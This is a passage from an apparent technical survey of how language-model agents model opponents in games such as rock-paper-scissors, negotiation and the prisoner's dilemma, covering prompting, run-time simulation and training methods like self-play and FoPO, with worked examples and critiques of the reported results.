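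The models fitted to prompted play did better. For GPT-4.1, simulated influence play closely matched how often the agent worked and switched and how much it earned. But it predicted individual choices poorly, giving GPT-4.1's actual choices a typical probability of roughly 55%. For people, influence play outperformed the biased coin by only about 2.3 standard errors.

The prompt may also have favoured the belief-based models. It makes the agent state a forecast and respond to it, which is how those models work, so they could fit the agent's choices well even if its forecasts were wrong. DeepSeek's choices came to resemble fictitious play while its predictions remained no better than chance.

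### A smaller benefit in rock-paper-scissors

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at reasoning levels 0, 1 and 2, with 40 rounds against each. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Only DeepSeek played both with and without the prompt.

| Player | Change in score per round for each extra opponent level | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.03 | Adaptive levels |
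| DeepSeek | −0.23 | Adaptive levels |
| DeepSeek, prompted | −0.12 | Fictitious play |
| GPT-5 | +0.06 | Recursive simulation |

The prompt didn't significantly change DeepSeek's average score, but it halved the drop in score as opponents became more sophisticated. Prompted DeepSeek must therefore have scored roughly 0.12 points a round lower against the level-0 program and roughly 0.12 higher against the level-2 program. We would expect this if the prompt made DeepSeek harder to exploit but also made it exploit its opponents less.

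Prompting had the opposite effect on the fitted models from the one it had in the inspection game. An agent with "adaptive levels" estimates how likely its opponent is to be at each reasoning level and responds to the resulting forecast. Unprompted DeepSeek was best described this way, while prompted DeepSeek looked more like an agent that only counts moves. Asking for the next move may have encouraged DeepSeek to look for the most common one. Sohail and colleagues suggest that the prompt was too vague for smaller models in this game, and that more specific instructions might help.

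GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek at every opponent level, and was the only player to do better as the opponent became more sophisticated. The researchers used the adaptive-levels model to estimate GPT-5's depth of reasoning from its choices. GPT-5 most often reasoned exactly one level above each program, which is the right depth for playing against it. People and DeepSeek clearly did this only against level 0.

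However, people faced all three programs in sequence, while each GPT-5 run faced only one, and the researchers combined three runs into one "participant". GPT-5 therefore adjusted its depth to its opponent without having to notice that the opponent had changed. It could also read the last ten rounds, which people had to remember. The depth estimates exclude the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model did not clearly identify the opponent's level. Runs with more correct adjustments did not score significantly higher, so the link between GPT-5's depth and its success is still uncertain.

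### What to put in the prompt

An agent needs enough history to distinguish the opponents it might face. Showing only the last ten rounds may be too little, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks identical to a program that always defects, because the agent can no longer see the earlier cooperation. Showing the full history avoids this, but weaker models may struggle with a long list. A reasonable compromise is to show the recent rounds along with counts for the whole game, including how the opponent responded to each of the agent's moves.

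The prompt should usually ask for the probability of the opponent's moves. Suppose the opponent in Battle of the Sexes has a 55% chance of choosing ballet. An agent that predicts only the most likely move will choose ballet and earn 0.55 × 7 = 3.85 points on average, while football would earn 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. Ballet is the better choice only if the opponent's chance of choosing it is above 59%, and a one-word prediction doesn't show whether it is. But the agent may not use the probability it states. Kang cites experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which models' decisions didn't consistently follow from their stated probabilities.

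Asking for a description of the opponent as well is riskier, because the longer structured answers in the hide-and-seek games helped GPT-5.4 in one role and badly hurt Qwen2.5-32B. If the opponent reacts to the agent, it probably makes more sense to ask how the opponent would respond to each possible move over the next few rounds, which would address the short-sightedness Kang describes.

Describing the opponent to a model can also change how it plays, though not always towards cooperation. Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it began to forgive a single defection. When they told it instead that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

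Models that already reason at length may not need the prompt. GPT-5 matched people in the inspection game without it, though the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt would have improved its play further. More reasoning doesn't always help. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested a DeepSeek-R1 model against tit-for-tat, the probability it gave the best action fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% by the end. Reasoning did help against the other four programs.

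### Checking that the forecast affects the move

A tester can start by measuring how often the agent's move is the best response to its own forecast of the opponent's move. Opponent-aware reasoning requires a high rate, but one is easy to get if the prompt tells the agent how to respond.

Because social chain-of-thought uses two prompts, the tester can also change the forecast between them. In the example at the start of this section, the tester would replace "ballet" with "football" and ask for the agent's choice again. If the agent still chooses ballet, the forecast in the prompt isn't determining its move.

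Having the agent play whole games with random forecasts would then show whether its own forecasts help it more than random ones do. In the inspection game, an agent that responded correctly to coin-flip forecasts would win half its rounds, the same share that DeepSeek won with its own forecasts.

Editing a model's forecast is harder when the model reasons in one long passage. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues questioned the model sentence by sentence, its answer about its opponent usually settled before its intended move did. The answer about the opponent settled 29% of the way through the reasoning for the program that always defects and 88% for tit-for-tat, while the intended move typically settled only at 98%. Changes in the answer about the opponent also predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse.

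This order suggests that the belief influences the move, but something else in the reasoning could influence both. So the researchers also deleted single sentences and measured how the model's predictions for the following text changed. In one game, deleting the sentence saying that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round changed the later sentences in which the model decided the opponent's type. A tester could use the same method on the final move by deleting every sentence that states a forecast and checking whether the agent still makes the same choice.

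## Adding an explicit opponent model and simulation at run time

In social chain-of-thought, a language model makes one forecast and then chooses one move. Researchers have also built programs that call the model many times before each move, record how the opponent seems to make decisions, and test possible moves against a simulated opponent. The model's weights don't change, so an agent can start adapting to a new opponent immediately.

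Most of these programs follow some version of this loop:

1. Record the opponent's latest move and the situation it faced.
2. Have the language model write hypotheses about how the opponent decides, or revise the existing ones.
3. Use each hypothesis to predict the opponent's next move, and update the hypothesis's score once the opponent has moved.
4. Propose several moves for the agent.
5. Simulate the opponent's reply to each of them, using the hypotheses that have predicted best.
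6. Play the move with the highest average payoff in the simulations, then return to step 1.

The loop resembles fictitious play, but it also works when counting the opponent's past moves doesn't help. In a negotiation, the opponent hardly ever sends the same message twice, so the agent uses written hypotheses instead of move frequencies and simulates outcomes instead of looking them up in a payoff table.

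### One simulated choice

Suppose a seller with a cost of £43 is about to make a final offer. The seller considers three prices and simulates the buyer's reply to each price 20 times.

| Price | Profit if the buyer accepts | Simulated acceptances | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | £17 | 4 of 20 | £3.40 |
| £55 | £12 | 12 of 20 | £7.20 |
| £50 | £7 | 18 of 20 | £6.30 |

The seller should ask for £55. An error in the simulation matters only if it changes which price looks best. If the real buyer is a tenth less likely to accept each price than the simulated one, £55 is still best. If the real buyer would accept £55 only half the time, £50 would have been better, but only by 30p.

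A simulated buyer that accepts too readily does more damage. If it accepts £60 half the time, the seller expects to earn £8.50 on average by asking that price. The seller therefore asks for £60, but earns £3.40 on average instead of £7.20.

Even a perfect simulation of the buyer is a poor guide to pricing if the seller runs it only once per price. The seller would then pick the highest price the simulated buyer happened to accept, which would be £55 only about half the time.

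*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such errors in longer negotiations. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the error in a move's estimated value is at most the sum of the opponent model's errors at each of the opponent's remaining turns. If the model's probabilities can be off by up to 0.05 at each of four turns, the estimate can be off by up to 0.20.

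They give the same limit for what the agent loses by acting on the model, but the loss can be nearly twice that limit. Suppose two offers would each earn the agent 1 point if accepted, and the opponent would accept one 60% of the time and the other 41%. A model that is off by ten percentage points could estimate these rates as 50% and 51%. The agent would then choose the worse offer and lose 0.19 points on average.

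### Simulated replies in repeated negotiation

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the method in two games that the same pair of agents played repeatedly. In the price game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget 63. In the exchange game, one agent held 25 units of a resource it valued at 0.5 and 5 units of a second resource it valued at 2.5, and the other agent's holdings and values were reversed.

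Simply showing agents their earlier negotiations rarely helped. When two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents played the price game 20 times and were told to learn from the past, they mostly did no better in the last five negotiations than in the first five.

In the full method, before each turn, the agent generates five strategies and writes a message for each. A second model reads the earlier negotiations, summarizes the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part until the simulated negotiation ends. The agent then sends the message that led to the highest simulated payoff.

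The table shows the gain in reward over a plain agent. Each figure is an unweighted mean of the published results for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two roles or starting positions.

| Method | Price game | Exchange game |
|---|---|---|
| Five different strategies, a model judges which is best | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Five ordinary samples, simulated opponent | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| Five different strategies, simulated opponent | 9.0 | 15.1 |
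| Strategies and simulations in one long answer | 3.4 | 0.7 |

In the price game, the agent gained more from having different strategies to choose from than from simulating the opponent. In the exchange game, it gained more from the simulation. Simulation can't help much if all five candidate offers are nearly the same.

The study doesn't fully separate the effect of a good opponent model from that of extra computation. Every method that compares candidate messages uses five, but simulating five whole negotiations takes many more calls than asking a model to judge five messages. Extended thinking alone also did well in one case, gaining Claude 27.5 points when it moved first in the exchange game, compared with 30.7 for the full method. In several other cases it lowered the score.

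Liu, Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the opponent model learns. As the history grew, the model more often picked the same best message as simulations with the actual opponent. A useful further test would be to give the simulator a different opponent's history. If the agent still gained as much, the gain would come mostly from planning ahead.

Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens as the plain agent with four candidates and gained 12.1 points, while ten candidates took 29 times as many tokens for a gain of 12.7. The simulations can run in parallel, so the agent's response need not take 29 times as long. The method seems worth the extra tokens for valuable negotiations that recur with the same partner, and a handful of varied candidates is probably enough.

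The simulator is also prompted to assume the best outcome for the agent when the result is uncertain. The agent therefore tries ambitious offers early and learns from the refusals, which is reasonable over many negotiations. In a single negotiation, the agent could repeat the seller's mistake with the £60 offer and have no chance to recover.

### Competing hypotheses

*Hypothetical Minds* (2024) introduced a design in which a language model writes several hypotheses about an opponent, such as "it counters my last move", and the agent relies on those that predict well. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, describe the scoring rule and add a way for the agent to reflect on its own play. After each round, a hypothesis's score V changes to

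new V = V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is +1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent accepts a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. If several qualify, it combines the three highest-scoring ones by vote.

If a hypothesis starts with a score of zero and always predicts correctly, its score rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. The agent therefore needs four rounds to trust it, which is a large part of the ten-round games in which Liu, Zhang and Wen tested the design. One wrong prediction then lowers even a perfect score of 1 to 0.40. This lets the agent react quickly when an opponent changes strategy, but it causes problems when the opponent is slightly random. The rock-paper-scissors bots of Wang and colleagues break their rule in one round out of ten, and after each exception the agent would stop trusting the correct hypothesis for at least a round or two.

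A false hypothesis can also survive because the agent's own behaviour makes its predictions come true. In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu, Zhang and Wen use, players get 6 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent defects against tit-for-tat, which then defects in return. The hypothesis "this opponent always defects" now predicts every move correctly, so the agent keeps defecting. The hypothesis's score doesn't show the mistake because the agent never sees what tit-for-tat does after cooperation. Liu, Zhang and Wen observed this kind of lock-in with the original design.

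Their version, the Reflective Hypothetical Mind, scores possible strategies by their expected payoff against the predicted move, minus a penalty for regret, measured against the opponent's actual move. The reflective agent did return to cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent, but regret over a single round can't be the reason. Defecting never causes regret in this game because it earns 4 points more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 2 more if the opponent defects. The change more likely came from GPT-4o's written reflections on the history, or from the new strategies it proposed when its results were poor.

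They compared five agents based on GPT-4o, with five runs against each opponent:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the reflective agent did best against three of six opponents, including tit-for-tat. Plain GPT-4o did best against the other three.
- In Battle of the Sexes, the reflective agent did best against most opponents, including one that alternated.
- In rock-paper-scissors, it beat the original design against opponents that changed their moves, and did about as well against opponents that always played the same one.
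- In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among three battlefields, its lead grew as the number of troops rose from three to six. The opponent cycled through its allocations.

One of the other agents, Reflexion, critiques its play after each round but keeps no opponent model. The reflective agent usually beat both Reflexion and the original design, which suggests that hypotheses and reflection work better together. However, Liu, Zhang and Wen don't report how many tokens the agents used or how often the hypotheses were right, so extra computation could explain part of the gain. This approach makes the most sense in games long enough for the agent to test several hypotheses, against opponents whose pattern GPT-4o misses on its own.

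### A separate model for each opponent

An agent facing several opponents also has to keep its beliefs about each one separate. EMO, the system presented in *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Zhang and Lu, 2025), builds a separate model of each opponent and uses a central validator to check that the models' conclusions are consistent with one another.

EMO was tested in two games of hidden roles, Avalon and Who Is the Undercover. In the latter, four players receive the same word and the fifth, who is undercover, receives a related one. The two words might be "manga" and "animation". Players take turns describing their word, then vote on who has the different one. If a player says that the medium often tells stories through visual panels, the model of that player might list manga, comics and graphic novels. It then reviews the list and drops the less likely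 words. If two models each label their player as undercover, the validator detects that this breaks the rules, which allow only one, and triggers a revision.

Yu, Zhang and Lu added EMO to five reasoning methods running on GPT-4 and compared them with the same methods without EMO. They report that EMO improved the agents' decisions and outperformed approaches with a single opponent model.

Each opponent's turn requires at least five calls, for an initial prediction, a critique, a revision, the validator's feedback and another revision. An agent with EMO therefore always does more computation than the same agent without it. The validator may also help mainly by enforcing the rules, which requires no insight into any particular player. A fairer baseline would give one model the same number of calls and let it check its conclusions against the rules.

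EMO is best suited to games in which several players hold different secrets that are linked by the rules. In a two-player price negotiation, the validator has little to check. For their experiments, Liu, Wang and colleagues adapted one part of EMO so that a model predicts the other side's budget or cost and passes the prediction to the agent. Their simulating agent did better than opponents that used this method.

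### A graph of the opponent's reasoning

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates describing the opponent from predicting its next move. The system draws a graph that leads from what the opponent can see, through what it might be thinking, to what it does. In a guessing game, the graph might run from last round's average to the opponent's estimate of this round's average to its guess.

After each move, a language model suggests why the opponent made it. The system adds the suggested steps to the graph and keeps the two intermediate ideas that come up most often. To make a prediction, the model works through the graph one step at a time. The system also gives it examples of its reasoning from earlier rounds in which it predicted that opponent correctly.

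Cao, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents in three games. In a game where five players try to guess 80% of the group's average guess, SOM won 53% of rounds on average, and an agent prompted to reason recursively about the others' choices came second with 45%. In an auction where players bid for water to stay alive, SOM survived for 7.8 rounds and the recursive agent for 7.1. SOM also won more often in the third game, Who Is the Undercover.

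They then added SOM's parts one at a time in the guessing game:

| Version | Average forecast error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| Graph from observations straight to the guess | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate ideas | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarer ideas removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of correct reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

The largest jump in wins, from 19% to 51%, came with only a small improvement in the forecasts. One explanation is that a player needs to predict the average guess, where errors about individual opponents can cancel out. Another is that the intermediate ideas helped GPT-4o choose its own guess. The last two improvements are within the 11-percentage-point margin the paper gives for the full system's win rate.

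Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the results. An agent that explored a tree of possible arguments used almost three times as many tokens as one that reasoned step by step, but won 22% of rounds compared with 35%. Building the graph takes about 97,000 tokens a game, compared with 25,000 for the recursive agent. Once the graph is fixed, as it was in the main tests, SOM uses 36,000. SOM is therefore most useful when the agent will meet the same opponents often enough to reuse the graph.

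The graph can also help a weaker model. When Llama 3 8B received the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built, its win rate against the same opponent rose from 7% to 31%. But these materials also contained GPT-4o's reasoning about the game in general. Giving Llama a graph built from a different opponent would show how much of the gain came from knowledge of the original opponent.

SOM can also store a wrong explanation after a correct prediction, because it saves every step that led to the prediction. An opponent with little money may bid low to save for later, while SOM records that it bid low because it wasn't thirsty. That explanation will keep giving correct predictions until the opponent becomes thirsty and still bids low. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the links in the graph are inferred from observed play and may not be the opponent's real reasons.

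### Simulating earlier versions of oneself

The three systems that Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, tested never look at an opponent's actual moves. They start with the strategy that Llama 2 70B suggests for a game and repeatedly look for a better reply. The language model proposes replies, and in two of the systems a program calculates how well each would do under the rules. The systems differ in what the new strategy has to beat:

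- BRIRLM replies to the previous strategy alone.
- FPIRLM replies to an equal mixture of all earlier strategies, as in fictitious play.
- PSROLM keeps a growing set of strategies, calculates a Nash equilibrium among them, and adds the model's most common reply to that equilibrium.

The last approach comes from policy-space response oracles, a method for training game-playing programs. The table shows how exploitable the resulting strategies were in three of the five games. Lower values are better.

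| Game | BRIRLM | FPIRLM | PSROLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordering tennis players for matches | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

BRIRLM did badly because its strategies cycled. In Colonel Blotto, each new strategy beat the previous one but could lose to the one before that, and the cycle repeated every three steps. Reasoning levels in rock-paper-scissors repeat for the same reason. Responding to a mixture of earlier strategies made the changes more gradual.

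In Colonel Blotto, all three systems did at least as well as Llama 2 alone, which favoured allocations that left one or two of the three battlefields empty. A player who leaves two empty can't win. The systems repaired such mistakes by searching and calculating, so their gains aren't evidence that they can model a real opponent. The finished strategy is also a fixed script by the definition used earlier, although it may be a strong one. There are only 45 possible allocations, so an ordinary program could have compared them all without a language model.

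This approach is worth using against an unknown opponent in a single game that is too large to solve exactly but whose payoffs a program can still calculate. Kempinski and colleagues could make it opponent-aware by starting the loop from the opponent's past moves instead of Llama's own first idea.

### Testing revisions while opponents change

Agents can also rewrite their own strategies between games. If their opponents do the same, an agent's score may improve only because the opponents got worse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, try to solve this problem with a system called OASE.

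Each agent has up to five written rules, such as "bid 90% of what the item is worth to you". A language model proposes four revisions, and the program compares each with the current rules in 64 pairs of simulated games. Both games in a pair have the same random events and the same opponents, which come from the eight most recent generations. The agent adopts a revision only if it earns at least 0.005 more on average than the current rules.

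The pairing makes the comparison more precise because both sets of rules are tested under the same luck. In the auction experiment, it halved the variance of the estimated gain. The remaining variance still implies a typical error of about 0.024, well above the 0.005 threshold, so some useless revisions could pass by chance. The paper also describes a stricter threshold that allows for this noise.

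Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran groups of four Qwen3.5-397B agents for 15 generations and compared OASE with agents that revised their rules without testing them. The distance figures measure how far the agents' final play was from the equilibrium.

| | OASE | Untested revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Auction: distance from equilibrium | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| Auction: revisions per generation | 0.78 | 3.98 |
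| Production game: distance from equilibrium | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Production game: revisions per generation | 0.73 | 4.00 |

In the production game, firms choose how much to make while knowing only their own costs. OASE agents reduced their distance to equilibrium in this game from 0.109 to 0.065. In the auction, they mainly stayed close to a reasonable starting point, so agents that never changed their rules might have done nearly as well.

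The auction also gives an agent little reason to model its opponents. Four bidders have values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If the other three bid a fraction c of their values, a bid of b wins with probability (b/c)³, as long as b is no higher than c. The expected profit for a bidder with value v is

(v − b) × (b/c)³

This is highest when b is three quarters of v, whatever c is, so an agent doesn't need to know whether its rivals bid 80% or 90% of their values.

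Distance from equilibrium is also an odd measure of opponent awareness, since an agent should depart from equilibrium to exploit weak opponents. OASE also runs 1,024 paired comparisons per generation, which the other agents don't. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say their experiments don't test the system's parts separately. Running the same tests against only the latest opponents would show whether the archive of older ones helps. OASE seems worth trying when simulated games take little compute and a bad change of strategy would do serious harm.

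### When the opponent model is wrong

Modeling and simulating an opponent at run time can be too slow for some tasks. *LLM-TOC* (2026) points out that calling language models during play adds substantial delay, and that the models can become less reliable as tasks get longer. In a short, low-stakes negotiation, the agent may not learn enough about its opponent to justify the extra model calls.

An agent stuck with a self-confirming hypothesis has to try a move for which the competing hypotheses predict different responses. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players have been defecting and five rounds are left. The opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, so the agent plans to cooperate for two rounds and continue only if the opponent starts cooperating too. If the opponent always defects, the agent loses 4 points. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, the agent loses 2 points in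 the first round and gains 4 in each of the next four, for a net gain of 14. The test is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above 4/18, or about 22%.

A simulated opponent may also behave too much like the agent, particularly if the same model plays both parts. For example, a seller that would accept a fair split might keep expecting a tough buyer to accept one too. To avoid this bias, Liu, Wang and colleagues used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the simulator when both real players were Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two models come from the same family and may still behave alike. A tester can compare the simulator's predictions with what the opponent did and with what the agent would have done in its place. If the predictions fit the agent better, the simulator is projecting the agent's behavior onto the opponent.

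Opponents that change are harder to handle. The negotiation simulator imitates the opponent's average past behaviour, so it lags when the opponent becomes tougher. A mathematical version of the method guarantees that, over time, the agent will do about as well on average as the best single strategy in hindsight, but even that strategy may do poorly against an opponent that regularly switches. The guarantee also depends on exact calculations and deliberate randomness, which the language-model version lacks. The proof that the Reflective Hypothetical Mind finds the best response assumes that the opponent never changes and that the correct hypothesis is on the list.

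An agent that is unsure of its opponent model can choose moves that do little harm if the model is wrong. *SAGE* (2026) gives an example from Goofspiel, a game in which players spend numbered cards to win prizes. Equilibrium play would almost certainly spend a 5 on a prize worth 5. The agent is 94% confident that its opponent gives up large prizes, and expects it to spend only a 1 or a 2. The agent therefore plays a 2. If it has misjudged the opponent, it loses this prize but still has the 5 for a later one.

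## Training agents to model their opponents

Simulating an opponent at run time takes extra model calls in every new game, whereas training changes the model's weights. A trainer can reward the model for the payoff it gets, have it copy good moves, reward it for predicting the opponent, or combine these. The choice matters because, as the hide-and-seek experiments showed, a model can learn to get higher payoffs without predicting its opponent accurately.

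### Rewarding payoff alone

Reinforcement learning that rewards only payoff gives an agent an incentive to model its opponent only if doing so increases its payoff against the opponents it trains with.

Suppose a buyer values an item at £100. Tough sellers accept no less than £70, soft sellers accept £50, and a question at the start reveals which kind the buyer is facing. If half the sellers are soft, always offering £70 earns £30 on average, always offering £50 earns £25, and asking first and matching the offer to the seller earns £40. If only one seller in twenty is soft, asking first earns £31, which is £1 more than always offering £70. Random variation could easily hide such a small advantage, and the buyer would learn to offer £70 every time without asking.

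*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trains a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against a single seller, a copy of the same model that a program stops from selling below cost. The reward for a deal is

R = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

A failed negotiation scores 0, and an offer above the budget scores −1. The buyer first learned to open very low, which made many negotiations fail. It then raised its opening offers a little, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of the possible deals. On new products, its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

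The trained buyer also did well against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not faced in training. Its published reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a GPT-5.4 buyer. The same table also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. The two figures can't both be right, because a quarter of its negotiations failed and scored zero. If 0.41 is the share, the reward is about 0.31, which is still higher than the GPT-5.4 buyer's. The trained buyer also beat the GPT-5.4 buyer against sellers instructed to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly everything.

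These results show that the buyer bargains hard against unfamiliar sellers, but not that it adapts to them. In one example, it opened at $10 for a $70 product and conceded slowly, which is a good strategy against many sellers even if the buyer learns nothing about them. The study didn't score forecasts or check whether the buyer's offers depended on what it had learned about the seller.

### Imitation before reward

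Bergemann and colleagues first trained two sizes of Qwen3 to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then rewarded them for their results against GPT-4.1. They kept o3-mini out of training to use as an unseen opponent.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of surplus, against GPT-4.1 | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 8B buyer's share of surplus, against o3-mini | 11% | 36% | 12% |
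| 14B seller's deal rate, against GPT-4.1 | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| 14B seller's deal rate, against o3-mini | 95% | 41% | 96% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and this carried over to negotiations with o3-mini. The reward stage then undid most of the change. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward for surplus, which was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, but positive for any profitable deal. When no price suited both sides, the 8B seller still agreed to a deal with o3-mini 4% of the time before imitation, 0.25% after it, and 6.5% after the reward stage.

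This explanation fits the 14B seller. After the reward stage, it captured about 40% of the available surplus against GPT-4.1, counting failed negotiations as zero. It captured at most 34% after imitation, so closing more deals did increase its share. The explanation doesn't fit the 8B buyer, which captured about 28% after imitation and could have captured at most 20% after the reward stage, even if it had closed every deal. For this model, the rewards for valid commands and consistent offers may have outweighed the reward for surplus.

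### Self-play and varied opponents

In self-play, the model trains against copies of itself. The opponent gets stronger as the model does, and the trainer doesn't have to build or pay for another one. But the copies behave like the model, so it may never train against an opponent that behaves differently.

Running self-play several times doesn't reliably fix this. *PopGen* (2026) describes a game in which two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Each agent trained by self-play went to one landmark every time, and a group of four such agents covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. In one of five runs, all four agents chose the same landmark. A partner trained with that group would have no reason to notice where the other player is heading.

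The harm from self-play depends on how much the opponent's strategy matters. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a language-model agent played a copy of itself 20 times in two Minecraft contests. In the contest where the opponent's strategy mattered a lot, the agent became specialised in playing against itself and did worse against a different opponent. In the other, practice could still help because it made the agent's own actions more efficient.

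One remedy is fictitious self-play, which keeps earlier versions of the model as opponents and trains the model to find the best response to a mixture of them. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this wastes games on versions that are far too weak or too strong. Prioritized fictitious self-play picks the more challenging versions more often. For example, if the trainer chooses opponents in proportion to how often they beat the model, a version that wins half its games appears five times as often as one that wins a tenth of them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also lists population-based training, which is another way to expose an agent to a broader mixture of opponents.

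However, a model doesn't always learn more from a different opponent. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compares training against weaker opponents, stronger opponents and the model itself, then tests the trained models against four opponents. Self-play gave the largest improvement. When the players' skill differed a lot, the better player kept winning with the same few moves, so there was less to learn from the games. This supports training against opponents of similar strength, but it doesn't show that copies of the model are better than a varied group of opponents at that strength.

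### Foresight Policy Optimization

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) keeps self-play but changes how the model learns from it. Its method, Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), accounts for the fact that the opponent will learn from the same game.

FoPO starts from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The model plays both sides of a conversation, and each side receives a reward at the end. Earlier moves by the same player receive a smaller share of that reward. PPO then makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. FoPO adds a third term to the update:

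new θ = θ + α∇O₁ − αβ∇KL + αη(O₁∇r₂)ᵀ(∇r₁∇O₂)

- θ is the model's weights, which both players share, and α is the size of each learning step.
- r₁ is the probability of the agent's move under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that played the game. r₂ is the same ratio for the opponent's reply.
- A₁ and A₂, the advantages, measure how much better each move turned out than expected for the player who made it.
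- O₁ = r₁A₁ and O₂ = r₂A₂ are the quantities that the two players try to raise. PPO also limits how far a single move can change the weights, a step called clipping.
- ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest.
- KL measures how far the model has drifted from the one it started as, and β sets the penalty for drifting.
- η sets the weight of foresight.

The last term comes from calculating how well the agent would do after the opponent's next learning step, η∇O₂, which moves in the direction that improves the opponent's own result. The first factor, O₁∇r₂, measures how a change in the opponent's reply would affect the agent. The second, ∇r₁∇O₂, measures how the agent's move affects what the opponent learns. An exact calculation would take too much compute for a large model, so FoPO drops part of it.

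If we multiply the two factors as the derivation implies and leave out clipping, the first and last terms of the update combine into

αA₁ × (1 + ηr₁A₂|∇r₂|²) × ∇r₁

FoPO therefore moves the weights in the same direction as PPO for each move, but by a different amount. Suppose r₁ is 1 and η|∇r₂|² is 0.2. If the agent's move worked because the opponent replied badly, with A₂ = −1, the update shrinks to 80% of its usual size, and if the reply was good for the opponent, with A₂ = +1, it grows to 120%. Shrinking the update makes sense because the opponent will probably learn not to repeat a bad reply, and a move that depends on one will then stop working.

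The update therefore depends on the opponent's reply and how well that reply turned out. FoPO doesn't require the model to forecast anything, and the trained agent has no separate opponent model.

#### Tasks and gains

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B on two games. In Cooperative RSA, a speaker describes a target object one feature at a time, and both players score more if the listener identifies it quickly. If the speaker says "circle" and three objects are circles, a good listener can rule out a rough circle, because a speaker who meant it would have said "rough". In Competitive Taboo, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word before saying it. The winner scores 1 and the loser scores −1.

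Both models first copied example conversations and then learned from self-play. FoPO did better than PPO in both games, RSA and Taboo. The table shows average scores on seven other games from the γ-Bench benchmark after training on both RSA and Taboo. The published averages for the untrained models don't match their scores on the individual games, so the first row uses averages recalculated from those scores.

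| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Imitation | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Imitation, then FoPO | 60.1 | 64.3 |

Imitation accounts for about two thirds of Llama's total improvement and half of Qwen's. FoPO outperforms PPO by 3.4 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen, and more than half of Qwen's margin comes from a single game.

It is also unclear whether foresight about the opponent causes this advantage. The researchers repeated the comparison with 20 Questions and Guess My City, in which the other player mostly answers questions. With Qwen, FoPO beat PPO by 2.2 and 2.4 points, as much as it did in the strategic games. With Llama, the gains were smaller, at 0.7 and 1.1 points. Since FoPO mainly changes the size of each update, a useful control would change the sizes by similar amounts at random. Scoring the models' forecasts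 would also help.

### EpiAgent

*EpiAgent* (2026) trains the forecast more directly. Before each move, the agent writes down a belief about the opponent's private information, such as "patient, will probably sell for $60". It then chooses an action based on that belief, the history and its own private information. A single model, Qwen2.5-3B, writes the beliefs and chooses the actions for both sides.

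In real negotiations the trainer often doesn't know the opponent's private information, so EpiAgent judges a belief by how well it predicts what the opponent does next:

belief reward = log p(o | h, a, z, ẑ)

Here o is the opponent's next response, h the history, a the agent's action, z the agent's own private information and ẑ its belief about the opponent. The model itself estimates the probability p, and the reward is adjusted for the length of the response. Suppose a seller refuses to lower the price, and the model gives that response a probability of 0.4 for a patient seller and 0.1 for an urgent one. The reward is then −0.92 for the belief "patient" and −2.30 for "urgent", so training makes the agent more likely to infer "patient" when a seller behaves this way.

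The reward for actions is separate:

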